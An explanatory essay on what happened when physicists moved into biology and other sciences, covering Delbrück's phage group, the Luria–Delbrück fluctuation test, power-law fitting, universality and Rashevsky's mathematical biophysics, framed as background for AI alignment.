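# What happened when physicists moved into biology, economics and social science, and what it suggests for AI alignment

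## What physics training teaches and how to judge its use elsewhere

Since the 1930s, groups of physicists have left physics for biology, economics, social science and computer science. They brought simple models, a search for universal laws and a lot of confidence in mathematics. Some helped found molecular biology. Others wrote elegant theories that experiments refuted or that researchers already working on the problem never adopted. Physicists now also work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The earlier moves show how physicists have fared in a host field, meaning a discipline they enter that has its own literature, methods and standards of evidence.

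That record covers seven moves into other fields, from the study of bacterial viruses that began in the late 1930s to recent formulas for how a neural network's error falls as the network grows. Physicists relied on much the same habits of thought in the successes and the failures, so it helps to know what those habits are and when they work in physics before asking why they worked in one field and not another.

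### Why physicists move

Physicists mostly change fields for ordinary reasons. Mark Raizen, an experimentalist who appears in Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (2024), dropped a line of research after more than a decade because it had become crowded and its talks repetitive. Larry Abbott, a particle theorist in the mid-1980s, faced a long wait for new data. He put an idea to the neuroscientist Eve Marder, who told him a week later that it was wrong, and the speed of that answer persuaded him to change fields. Nabil Iqbal, a string theorist, wanted to work on practical problems after volunteering on a COVID-19 task force.

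Physicists also change fields for jobs and pay. Of an estimated 43,050 working-age people with US physics doctorates in 2023, 24,450 worked in business or industry and 14,500 in educational institutions, according to Physics Today's *What can physicists do*, and industry generally pays better. All of these are good reasons to leave a field, but they are little help in judging whether the next field has a problem that physics can solve.

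### The working habits

Redish, a physicist, and Cooke, a biologist, spent more than 500 hours discussing how to teach physics to biology students. In *Learning Each Other's Ropes* (2012), they report that introductory physics stresses reasoning from a few mathematical principles, thinking with equations, and constraints that hold regardless of a system's internal details. They offer this as a rule of thumb from experience and did no survey.

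Physicists like to begin with the simplest system that shows an effect. They use a weight on a spring, for example, to represent almost anything that vibrates. This is a toy model, a model deliberately oversimplified to show how one mechanism works. Some of the biologists who worked with Redish and Cooke thought the spring was useless until the physicists showed how to extend it to real biological cases.

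Physicists also estimate magnitudes before they calculate anything carefully. At the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi stood about ten miles from the explosion, dropped scraps of paper, saw the blast shift them about two and a half metres and put the yield at 10,000 tons of TNT. The established figure is about 21,000 tons, as Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, note, and part of that energy left as radiation and never entered the blast wave. Fermi left no working. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructs a likely route:

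- The shift of the paper, in a wave roughly 500 metres thick, implies a peak air speed of about 3.4 metres per second.
- That speed implies about 1,500 tons' worth of energy in the passing wave.
- A formula in a 1944 Los Alamos report implies that about 15 per cent of the original energy would still be in the wave at that distance, which gives 10,000 tons.

If Katz is right, the famous estimate relied on a specialist theory of blast waves that colleagues had already worked out. A physicist making a quick estimate in another field may have no such theory to use, or may not know that one exists.

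Another habit is to drop detail. Air and water obey the same equations of flow although their molecules have little in common, and such cases teach physicists to ask what they can safely ignore. They also watch for two patterns, power laws (gravity weakens with the square of distance) and phase transitions (water freezes). They prefer compact theories, such as Newton's law of gravity, which covers both a falling stone and the orbit of the Moon. Bialek (2015), in *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, defines theoretical physics as "the search for simple and universal mathematical descriptions" of nature, whereas much of modern biology explores complexity and diversity. Bialek, who builds such theories, takes that contrast as a challenge, though many people take it as proof that a physicist's kind of theory cannot work in biology.

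Redish and Cooke tell a small story about the contrast. An earthworm absorbs oxygen through its skin and uses it throughout its body. Treat the worm as a cylinder of radius R, length h and density d. If each square centimetre of skin absorbs an amount A of oxygen per hour, and each gram of worm needs an amount B, the worm can breathe only if

A × 2πRh > B × πR²hd, which simplifies to R < 2A/(Bd).

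The length cancels, so the calculation sets no limit on how long a worm can be, but on the values given for the common earthworm its radius cannot exceed about half a centimetre. The physicists in the working group reacted with "Way cool!" The biologists found it uninteresting, because organisms do not grow that way. Both had a point, since the limit is real but answers a question about growth that no biologist had asked. The group's final version of the problem kept the algebra and added a question about how larger animals might have got around the limit, which leads to gills and lungs.

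### Power laws, and why a straight line proves little

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and that power is called the exponent. Many of the power laws in the cases ahead describe how often events of different sizes occur. If the frequency of an event of size x is proportional to 1/x², the exponent is 2. Doubling the size then makes an event four times rarer, and multiplying it by ten makes the event a hundred times rarer. These ratios are the same whatever size you start from, so there is no typical size. Newman compares human heights with town sizes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, while the population of New York is at least 150,000 times that of the smallest American town.

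The exponent of a power law depends on whether one counts events of a given size or events of *at least* that size. The second count has an exponent lower by one, so in the example above, doubling the minimum size only halves the count.

Taking logarithms turns the relation p(x) = C/x^α into log p = −α log x + constant. A power law therefore makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes (a log-log plot), and the slope gives the exponent. For a long time, researchers plotted their data this way and, if they saw a straight line, concluded that the data followed a power law.

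The inference is weak because other distributions make nearly straight lines too. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* warns that for some distributions that stretch can cover several powers of ten. The distribution most often responsible is the log-normal, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. On a log-log plot it is a parabola, which bends very little if the distribution is broad. If the natural logarithm of the quantity has a standard deviation of 3, the slope changes by only about 0.25 over each tenfold increase in size, and scatter in the data can easily hide that.

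Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight when plotted on logarithmic axes. Rather than judge by eye, they fit a power law, measure the largest gap between the fit and the data, and generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law. If no more than a tenth of the artificial sets fit as badly as the real one, they reject the power law. If the power law survives, they compare it with rival distributions.

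They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other people had conjectured to follow power laws. Seven failed outright, including earthquakes, wildfires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Of the 17 that passed, the power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text, and the log-normal remained possible for all but one of the 24. Choosing between the two distributions matters most for extrapolation, because curves that agree over the observed range can give very different estimates of how often a much larger event will occur.

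Newman reports the conventional view that many different mechanisms produce power laws. Finding a genuine power law is therefore not enough to identify its cause. A theory that yields the right exponent has passed a test, but often several rival theories would pass it too.

### Phase transitions and universality

An iron magnet weakens as it warms, and at about 770 °C its magnetism disappears. Physicists call this abrupt change in the metal's overall state, produced by a smooth change in temperature, a phase transition. An order parameter is a measurable quantity that shows which phase a system is in. For iron it is the magnetisation, which is zero above the critical temperature and grows from zero as the iron cools below it. In other transitions, such as freezing, the order parameter jumps.

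*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains the Ising model, the standard toy model of a magnet. The model puts an arrow on every point of a grid, and each arrow points either up or down. Neighbouring arrows have lower energy when they point the same way, and heat disturbs them at random. Most arrows line up when the grid is cold, but ups and downs cancel when it is hot. The model is far simpler than real iron, which lets physicists work out when a phase transition is possible at all. Ernst Ising found no phase transition for arrows along a line, but Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths later proved that a two-dimensional grid does have one.

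Kadanoff points out that, strictly, no finite system has a phase transition. The change from one state to another only becomes steeper as the number of parts grows. A lump of iron has so many atoms that the difference doesn't matter in practice. In a model of a few hundred voters or traders it may matter, and an apparent tipping point may be a gradual change in the real population.

Physicists trust such crude models because of universality, the finding that systems with different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour. Near a critical point, averaging over larger and larger blocks of the system removes most microscopic details. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Is higher-order physics different?*, list what remains: the symmetry of the order parameter, the number of spatial dimensions, the range of the interactions, the conservation laws and the presence of disorder. Systems that match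 on these have the same critical exponents. In certain sheared flows, turbulence sets in with the exponents of a simple model of contagion on a grid. The Ising model describes magnets, fluids and alloys, and Goldenfeld (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*, adds the yearly harvests of pistachio trees.

For the same reason, adding realism to a minimal model does not necessarily improve it. Detail that would average out makes the mathematics harder without changing the main result. This is physicists' best defence when a specialist complains that their model leaves things out, and in the right conditions it is a very good one.

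Those conditions need checking, however. Villegas and Meloni examine recent claims that interactions among groups of three or more create a new kind of physics, and find that such claims usually appeal to universality, "precisely the property least often checked". Universality also leaves out some of what people most want to know, including the exact point at which a system changes, which an epidemiologist or a central banker would probably ask for first. It fixes exponents but not the temperature at which a particular magnet loses its magnetism. Goldenfeld's group did not try to predict the exact point at which flow in a pipe turns turbulent, because that number is not universal.

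### Three kinds of model

A lack of realism may invalidate a model or be irrelevant, depending on what the model is for. Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, divides physicists' models in economics into phenomenological, metaphorical and realistic ones, and the division works equally well in other fields.

A phenomenological model describes an observation in concise mathematics without necessarily explaining it. Bouchaud's example is modelling share prices as Brownian motion, an accumulation of small random steps. Such a model succeeds if it fits data not used to build it, and does so better than rival formulas. Brownian motion fails that test for large price moves, which are much more common than it predicts.

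Metaphorical models, which include most toy models, illustrate a mechanism. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how people who would each be content in a mixed neighbourhood can still end up in completely separate ones, because every household that moves changes the neighbourhood for those who stay. Nobody should expect it to predict the pattern of segregation in Chicago. It succeeds if the mechanism still appears when the arbitrary assumptions are changed and if someone then finds it at work in a real place. Until someone finds it there, the model shows only what could happen. Near a phase transition, the Ising model also gives numerically correct exponents for real materials because of universality, but we can't assume the same accuracy from a toy model of a city or a market until someone demonstrates universality there.

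Realistic models are meant to rebuild a system from the bottom up. In social science they are usually agent-based models, which are computer simulations that show what many individuals produce together when each follows a set of rules. These models should meet a stricter standard, because a simulation with many adjustable settings can match the past for the wrong reasons. The rules should come from observed behaviour, and the simulation should reproduce large-scale facts that nobody tuned it to match and correctly predict the effects of interventions.

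Bouchaud concedes that the categories overlap and that the simpler kinds of model are sometimes a first step towards a realistic one. The risk is that people come to trust a model because it works well as a metaphor, and then use it to make forecasts.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions make seven rather different cases comparable:

1. Did the work make a prediction that could have failed?
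2. Did the prediction survive the test?
3. Did the host field adopt the work?
4. Did the newcomers know the existing literature?

The first two are separate because a refuted prediction can still be useful, as Abbott's was. A metaphorical model's prediction may be qualitative, as long as some observation would count against it. A field can ignore good work or adopt bad work, so adoption doesn't show whether the work is correct. But work that nobody in the host field uses has not helped that field. Bouchaud himself says econophysics has had "very little" influence on mainstream economics.

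The fourth question is included because host fields raise it so often. McCauley's *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"* quotes four economists whose first complaint was that physicists lacked awareness of work already done in economics. Mark Bowick, who has worked in string theory and soft-matter physics, told Physics Today that people trained in one field "tend to undervalue" the others.

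The physicist Lord Rayleigh's 1907 work on how people tell where a sound comes from, which Bialek recounts, shows how the questions apply. With high notes, the head casts an acoustic shadow, so the nearer ear hears a louder sound. With low notes, the wavelength is longer than the head is wide and there is no shadow, so anyone who can locate them must be sensitive to the difference in timing between the two ears. Most researchers then believed that the ear could not detect such differences. Rayleigh tested listeners and found that they could. He also knew the literature, and explicitly sided with William Rutherford's 1886 view against Hermann von Helmholtz's. The host field took up the problem, although more than fifty years passed before anyone recorded from a neuron that compares the timing at the two ears.

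## The phage group and the start of molecular biology

Molecular biology explains heredity and other processes of life through the molecules that carry them out. It took shape between the 1930s and 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA. One of the groups that built the field, led by the theoretical physicist Max Delbrück, studied bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. People who argue that physicists can succeed in another science often start with him. The group did succeed, but nobody found the new physics that first drew Delbrück to biology, and biologists did much of the work that made the group famous.

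### From Copenhagen to Caltech

Delbrück took his doctorate in 1930 with a thesis on the chemical bond in lithium. He then spent part of 1931 with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, where he roomed with George Gamow, a physicist who later tried to work out the genetic code by theory. Bohr was extending his idea of complementarity, under which light can be described as waves or as particles, but not as both at once. He suspected that an experimenter who located every molecule in an animal might similarly lose the chance to observe it as a living animal. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993) quotes Delbrück as finding this "intriguing and annoying at the same time", because Bohr did not know enough biology. Bohr's lecture "Light and Life", in August 1932, confirmed Delbrück's decision to learn biology himself.

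He took a job in Berlin as theoretical assistant to the physicist Lise Meitner, partly because her institute was near a biology institute, and gathered a private discussion group that often met at his mother's house. Its most important members were Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, a Russian geneticist who bred fruit flies, and Karl Zimmer, who studied how the effects of radiation depend on the dose. In 1935 the three published *On the Nature of Gene Mutation and Gene Structure*.

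Genes posed an obvious puzzle for a physicist. A gene passes unchanged through many generations, in a warm cell full of chemical activity, yet now and then it changes abruptly, and radiation makes such changes more common. Delbrück proposed that a gene is a molecule whose atoms sit in energy wells. A mutation is then a jump to another stable arrangement, and it needs enough energy to get over the barrier between the two. The average wait for heat alone to supply that energy is roughly

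wait = τ × e^(E/kT),

where E is the height of the barrier, kT is the typical energy of heat at temperature T, and τ is about the time of one atomic vibration, say 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. If the barrier is 30 times kT, the wait is about a tenth of a second. At 50 times it is more than a year, and at 60 times it is tens of thousands of years. Ordinary chemical bonds can therefore make a gene very stable, while a single burst of ionising radiation carries enough energy to change it.

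The paper came out in a little-known Göttingen journal and so had, in Delbrück's words, "a funeral first class". The three men also made an important mistake in assuming that genes were proteins, as Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016) notes. But the paper found a very useful reader in Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor bored with medicine, who came across it while dabbling in physics in Rome, according to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbrück jackpots and epiphanies*.

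In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation offered Delbrück a fellowship, and he left Nazi Germany for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group. He found its specialised vocabulary too hard to master in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar on phage by Emory Ellis, who worked at Caltech, he went to ask Ellis about it. Ellis showed him plaques, the clear spots that appear on a layer of bacteria wherever one virus has multiplied. Delbrück saw a chance to do "simple experiments on something like atoms in biology", and asked to join in. The geneticist Hermann Muller had already suggested phage in 1922 as the simplest possible model for studying genes.

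### Counting viruses

Ellis was already charting how phages multiply when Delbrück arrived, and the two refined the method into the one-step growth experiment, which they published in 1939. They mixed phages with bacteria and gave the phages a few minutes to attach. Then they diluted the mixture heavily, so that any phages released later would rarely meet a fresh bacterium. At intervals they spread samples on plates of bacteria and counted the plaques.

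An infected bacterium that has not yet burst makes only one plaque, however many phages it contains, because they all come out in the same place. The count stays flat at first, climbs steeply while the bacteria burst, and then levels off. The length of the first flat stretch is the time a phage needs to multiply, about 20 minutes in Hayes's account. The ratio of the second level to the first is the number of phages released per cell. If 50 plaques become 5,000, each infected bacterium released about 100 phages. Without the dilution, the new phages would start a second round of infection before the first had finished, and the count would not rise in a single clear step.

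Ellis and Delbrück also diluted infected bacteria so that few tubes received more than one, which let them measure how many phages a single cell released. Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who later worked with the group, remembered Delbrück's early phage papers as a "little green island of logic" among conflicting reports and pointless polemics.

Engineering and Science's *Delbruck* overstates Delbrück and Luria's originality when it credits them with making a fresh start and setting aside 25 years of other people's results. The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet had essentially anticipated the single-cell experiment, and Hayes credits Burnet and Martin Schlesinger with laying the foundation of modern phage research. But Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet moved to other work, and neither left students to continue the research. Ellis went back to studying tumours after a year.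 Delbrück had found a good problem that almost nobody else was working on, which is a much easier way into a science than joining Morgan's work on fly genetics.

### The fluctuation test

When phages attack a flask of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the bacteria burst. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and their descendants resist the virus. Bacteriologists disagreed about how this resistance arose. Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of phage, believed that contact with the virus made some bacteria resistant. Burnet and others believed that a few bacteria had mutated by chance before the virus arrived. Nobody could check directly, since the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus.

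The dispute mattered well beyond phage because many bacteriologists thought bacteria passed on acquired characteristics and had no ordinary genes. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* repeats an old description of bacteriology as the last stronghold of Lamarckism.

Luria, by then at Indiana University, tried to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria and got very different answers from day to day. In February 1943, at a faculty dance, he watched a colleague feed dimes into a slot machine, lose most of them and then hit the jackpot. It occurred to him that the variation in his counts might itself settle the question. He wrote to Delbrück, who sent back a worked-out mathematical theory. Their joint paper, *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943), carries the footnote "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L."

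Suppose first that contact with the virus causes resistance. Every bacterium then has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. If an experimenter grows many separate cultures and exposes each one, the number of survivors per culture will follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events and has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equal to its mean.

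Now suppose that bacteria mutate at random while the culture is growing. A mutant that appears just before the end leaves hardly any descendants, but one that appears ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand, all resistant. Most cultures will therefore contain few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture will contain a great many.

Robert Robbins gives an example in his introduction to a 2001 reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper. Of 64 bacteria, 12 are resistant, and these belong to two families, one of eight and one of four. If all 64 are mixed and dealt into eight groups, the groups might contain 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 resistant bacteria, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. If the families are kept together, the groups contain 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is still 1.5 but the variance is 7.75.

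For the general argument, we measure time in generations. Let N be the final number of bacteria and *a* the chance that a bacterium mutates in one generation.

- At a point *g* generations before the end, the culture holds N/2^g bacteria, so about aN/2^g of them mutate.
- Each of those mutants leaves 2^g resistant descendants, so that generation contributes aN resistant bacteria on average, whatever *g* is.
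- The number of mutations is a Poisson count, with variance aN/2^g. Multiplying a count by 2^g multiplies its variance by 4^g, so the generation contributes aN × 2^g to the variance.

Early and late generations therefore contribute equally to the mean, but each generation contributes twice as much to the variance as the one after it, so most of the variance comes from rare early mutations.

Luria first checked his counting method by taking repeated samples from a single culture. He then sampled cultures he had grown separately, each from a few bacteria.

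| Samples | Resistant colonies in each | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one culture | 14, 15, 13, 21, 15, 14, 26, 16, 20, 13 | 16.7 | 15 |
| One from each of twenty cultures | 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0, 35 | 11.35 | 694 |

After Luria and Delbrück corrected for sampling error, the variance in the second row was about 60 times the mean. Every experiment of this kind gave the same lopsided pattern. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, the second row should have looked much like the first.

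The theory also gave the mutation rate. If the average number of mutations per culture is m, the Poisson distribution implies that a fraction p₀ = e^(−m) of the cultures will have none, so m = −ln p₀. In one experiment Luria plated 87 small cultures in full and found no resistant bacteria in 29 of them. That makes p₀ one third and m about 1.10. Each culture held about 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria, so the mutation rate per bacterium was roughly 0.46 × 10⁻⁸ in the unit of time that makes the equations simplest, which is somewhat longer than one division. The rate per division is 0.32 × 10⁻⁸, or about one mutation in 300 million divisions.

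In nearly every experiment, though, the counts varied even more than the theory predicted. A second estimate of the mutation rate, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, was also about five times higher than the first. Luria and Delbrück traced both problems to an excess of cultures with very large counts and suggested possible reasons for it, such as a higher mutation rate in fast-growing bacteria. These problems did not support the rival hypothesis, which predicted far too little variation.

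They also left open whether their result held generally. That caution turned out to be wise, because some bacteria do acquire heritable immunity from contact with a virus, through the CRISPR system. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, observe that the results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain.

The fluctuation test is hard to improve on by the standards set out for these cases. Two existing hypotheses predicted different numbers, and the results could have supported either one. Luria and Delbrück knew the literature and cited d'Herelle and Burnet. Bacterial genetics grew from their paper.

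### Standard viruses and shared criticism

Up to 1944 most phage researchers worked on viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so nobody could safely compare one laboratory's results with another's. Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, under which its members agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. This gave them a model system, a simple organism or set-up that many researchers agree to study so that their results can be compared. (Researchers in AI have borrowed the related term "model organism" for models they deliberately train to misbehave.)

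In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on arithmetic with large numbers, exponential functions and some calculus. The students included biologists, biochemists and physicists, among them Leo Szilard, who took the course in 1947. Of the about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

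Delbrück said he had copied the group's manners from Bohr's circle, where people told each other what they were doing and thinking and did not care who had priority. He was also a severe critic, famous for responding to new results with "I don't believe a word of it". He would lock colleagues up at Caltech's marine station for three days with paper and pencils while they wrote papers and criticised each other's drafts. Before a virus conference in 1950, participants circulated written statements for the others to study. According to the preface of *Viruses 1950* (1950), some of them went on arguing for three more days around camp fires in Death Valley.

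None of this required physics, and the group included people from other fields from the start. Luria had trained as a doctor, and Alfred Hershey, the third founder, was a microbiologist. Delbrück taught at Vanderbilt University from 1940 to 1947, and his only recruit there, August Doermann, had just taken a doctorate in the genetics of a mould. Partners like these knew how to keep bacteria alive and which questions other biologists would care about. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in 1969.

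### DNA and the neglect of biochemistry

The group's method worked well for counting and crossing viruses, but it could not show what a gene was made of, which was a question for chemistry. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York published good evidence on that question. They had purified a substance that passes a heritable trait from one type of pneumonia bacterium to another, and it appeared to be DNA.

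Delbrück and Luria must have known about Avery's work. Both visited him before he published, and Avery's brother, a colleague of Delbrück's at Vanderbilt, showed Delbrück a long letter in which Avery cautiously suggested that DNA might be the genetic material. Hayes gives some fair reasons why they did not act on it. The effect seemed peculiar to one species of bacterium, most people thought DNA was too repetitive to carry information, and traces of protein might have contaminated the samples. But Hayes thinks the most important reason was that the evidence came from biochemistry. Luria later admitted that he and Delbrück had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", perhaps partly unconsciously. There was a similar split later between Delbrück's group and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* reports that the two groups hardly exchanged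 information.

In his address *A Physicist Looks at Biology*, Delbrück (1949) considered using radioactive tracers to follow the materials from which an infected bacterium builds new viruses, but he could not see how such experiments would give a clue to the chemistry of replication. Three years later, a member of his own group ran a decisive experiment with tracers.

*Independent functions of viral protein and nucleic acid in growth of bacteriophage* (Hershey and Chase, 1952) reports experiments on phage T2, which consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. The protein contains sulphur and the DNA contains phosphorus, so Hershey and Chase could label the protein with radioactive sulphur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus. They let the labelled phages attach to bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to tear off whatever remained on the outside. This removed most of the protein, but most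 of the DNA had entered the bacteria, which went on to produce new phages.

Hershey and Chase concluded only that the protein probably has no function in the growth of phage inside the cell and that "The DNA has some function". Hayes considers the experiment less rigorous than Avery's, yet it persuaded the phage group. It came from one of their own members and used a virus they all knew, which often makes people trust a result more but isn't a good reason to. Delbrück's doubt about tracers was correct in a narrow sense, because the experiment identified the genetic material but did not explain how it copies itself. Watson and Crick explained that in 1953, using X-ray pictures and chemical measurements from outside the group.

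### What the model systems left out

Choosing a few standard phages also had a drawback. Some phages lie dormant in the bacterium they enter instead of killing it, pass to its descendants as it divides, and may emerge many generations later. Biologists call this lysogeny, and several had reported it since the 1920s. Delbrück doubted these reports and suspected contamination. The phages T1 to T7 all kill their hosts, so the group's own experiments were unlikely to show that he was wrong.

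André Lwoff, a microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, took up the question around 1949. He followed single bacteria as they divided in fresh drops of liquid, where there was no free phage to explain the result, and showed that each bacterium carried the ability to produce phage. Lwoff had met the group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and liked it very much, but he came from a different tradition and used a different bacterium.

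By then Delbrück was losing interest in phage, which he thought was in good hands. He wanted to know how living things sense the world, and he again looked for the simplest organism that would do. He chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalk is one giant cell. The stalk responds to light, gravity, stretching and nearby objects, in each case by changing its growth rate, which an experimenter can measure. Delbrück organised another group and, from 1965, a series of eight summer workshops that drew more than 100 people.

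Delbrück led the research on the fungus *Phycomyces* using much the same methods, but it did not succeed as the phage research had. Robinson, in the encyclopedia entry *Delbrück, Max*, judges that the fungus had too little in common with animals for researchers to learn much about animal perception from it. It was also poorly suited to genetics, because researchers repeatedly failed to insert new DNA into it stably. Phage had worked so well because its genes are made of the same material as those of its host and of every animal. Delbrück could not have known that in 1938, so his success was partly luck.

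### The new laws that never came

Delbrück's first hope fared worst. In the 1949 address he still thought that some features of living cells, perhaps even replication, might be complementary to atomic physics, so that biologists would need new concepts. The idea was vague, but evidence could count against it, and did. Genes turned out to copy themselves through ordinary chemistry, and, as Engineering and Science noted after the 1969 Nobel Prize, biologists never met a paradox like the one that waves and particles had posed for physicists.

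In the same address, Delbrück explained why physicists' habits might fail in biology. A cell, he said, carries a billion years of its ancestors' experience, and nobody should expect to explain "so wise an old bird in a few simple words". His example was Weber's law, under which the smallest change in a stimulus that an organism can detect is proportional to the stimulus's starting level. A cell that can just detect 5 extra units of light on top of 100 needs 50 extra on top of 1,000. A physicist would look for a deeper law behind this regularity, but Delbrück warned that there might be none, since natural selection could have produced it simply because it was useful.

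Erwin Schrödinger, another physicist and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had brought the hope to a wide public in *What Is Life?* (1944). He presented Delbrück's 1935 model as the only possible picture of the gene and predicted that living matter would probably reveal "other laws of physics". His book has influenced later accounts of what Bohr meant. Bohr held that explanations by purpose and explanations by mechanism exclude each other but are both needed to describe life, which is different from predicting a new law. The Scientist's *Fascinating Bohr* notes that he did not believe in a special vital force either.

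Most biologists took little notice of Schrödinger's book, but it brought several excellent physicists into phage research. Watson, whose background was in biology, said that the legendary Delbrück described in the book had been his main incentive. *Deep Reads* points out that neither the book nor the 1935 paper mentions phage, so readers could not have learned from the book what to work on. Schrödinger's readers came looking for new laws and found a field that already had a good experimental system, a summer course and people who would tell them when they were wrong.

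### The dispute over credit

Historians and participants still disagree about how much physics contributed. Gunther Stent, one of Delbrück's early colleagues at Caltech, credited the group with bringing "previously unknown standards of experimental design, deductive logic, and data evaluation" to microbial genetics (quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993). He also thought that Bohr influenced biology through Delbrück. Seymour Cohen, a biochemist who had worked on phage, objected in 1975 that accounts like Stent's gave biochemists too little credit. Avery's story is good evidence for Cohen's view, and so is Hershey and Chase's experiment, which depended on knowing which elements occur in which molecules.

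The historian Lily Kay argued that the Rockefeller Foundation's money and priorities helped shape what kind of biology people did. Delbrück's career fits her argument closely. The foundation paid for his stay with Bohr, brought him to Caltech and covered half his salary at Vanderbilt on condition that he had half his time free for biology. It also helped fund the fluctuation test. Few physicists who change fields get several years of funding to learn the new one.

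Evelyn Fox Keller, who trained in physics before turning to the history and philosophy of biology, argued that molecular biologists borrowed the authority, language and attitudes of physics more than its technical content. The fluctuation test mostly supports her argument. Delbrück's mathematics was clever, but it was statistics, not physics, and the central idea came from Luria. Stent still has a point, though. Bacteriologists had argued about resistance for two decades without working out what each side's view predicted for a row of test tubes. Luria, a doctor, and Delbrück, a physicist, did so within a few months.

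## Biological theory without experiments: Rashevsky and the genetic code

While Delbrück was learning to count viruses, another theoretical physicist, Nicolas Rashevsky, was trying to give biology mathematical foundations with almost no experiments. Rashevsky was born in Ukraine, took his doctorate in Kiev and from 1924 worked for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, where he studied how tiny droplets in a liquid grow and split. At a social occasion he asked a biologist whether living cells divide the same way. The biologist answered that nobody knew and nobody could know, because this was biology, and Rashevsky took that as a challenge.

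### A cell made of equations

Rashevsky began with a spherical droplet of radius r in a liquid that contains a food substance at concentration n₀, as Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky’s Mathematical Biophysics*, describes. Food enters through the surface, and a chemical reaction uses it up throughout the interior. If n is the concentration inside, and h and q are constants for how easily food enters and how fast it reacts, then

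food entering per second = 4πr² × h(n₀ − n),

food used per second = (4/3)πr³ × qn.

When the two balance, n = n₀/(1 + qr/3h), so the concentration inside falls as the droplet grows. As with the earthworm, supply depends on surface area and demand on volume.

Rashevsky then looked for the size at which the droplet would divide. Surface tension works against division, because two equal spheres have about 26 per cent more surface than one sphere of the same total volume. He therefore supposed that the cell's chemical activity produces forces that overcome surface tension once the cell reaches a critical size. Below that size a slightly squashed cell becomes round again, and above it the distortion grows until the cell splits.

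Ralph Lillie, a physiologist at the University of Chicago, also compared the cell to a suspended oil droplet. He worked out what the comparison implied for real cells, then put sea-urchin eggs into diluted seawater and counted how many burst. Rashevsky, by contrast, took his facts from other people's papers, and his cells were idealised spheres that corresponded to no particular organism. Animal cells turned out to pinch themselves in two with a contracting ring of protein filaments, which studying droplets would not have revealed.

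### What the biologists objected to

Rashevsky came to Chicago in 1934 on Rockefeller money and began to speak at the Cold Spring Harbor symposia. The formula he presented in 1936 for the speed of a nerve impulse contained a constant, k. The physiologist Harry Grundfest pointed out that the measured value of k changes with the type of stimulus and the experimental set-up, which the theory did not allow for. Other speakers cited particular experiments and doubted that his general theory could explain them.

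These critics did not object to mathematics itself. Physiologists had used equations for nerve excitation since at least 1908, and Archibald Hill's 1936 theory was very similar to one Rashevsky had published in 1933. The neurophysiologist Bernard Katz compared the two and found little fundamental difference, except that Hill had tested the predictions extensively. Population geneticists such as Ronald Fisher also started from drastically simplified cases, and biologists took up their work because they could check its consequences in nature.

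Rashevsky defended his work by arguing that a young theoretical science should not have to justify itself by results. In *Foundations of Mathematical Biophysics* (1934), he compared biologists' attitude towards mathematics with the dislike practical engineers often show for pure research. Two years later he wrote that his field was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". He presented this as the method of theoretical physics, but as Abraham points out, physicists also expect a theory to predict new observations, and Rashevsky rarely mentioned prediction.

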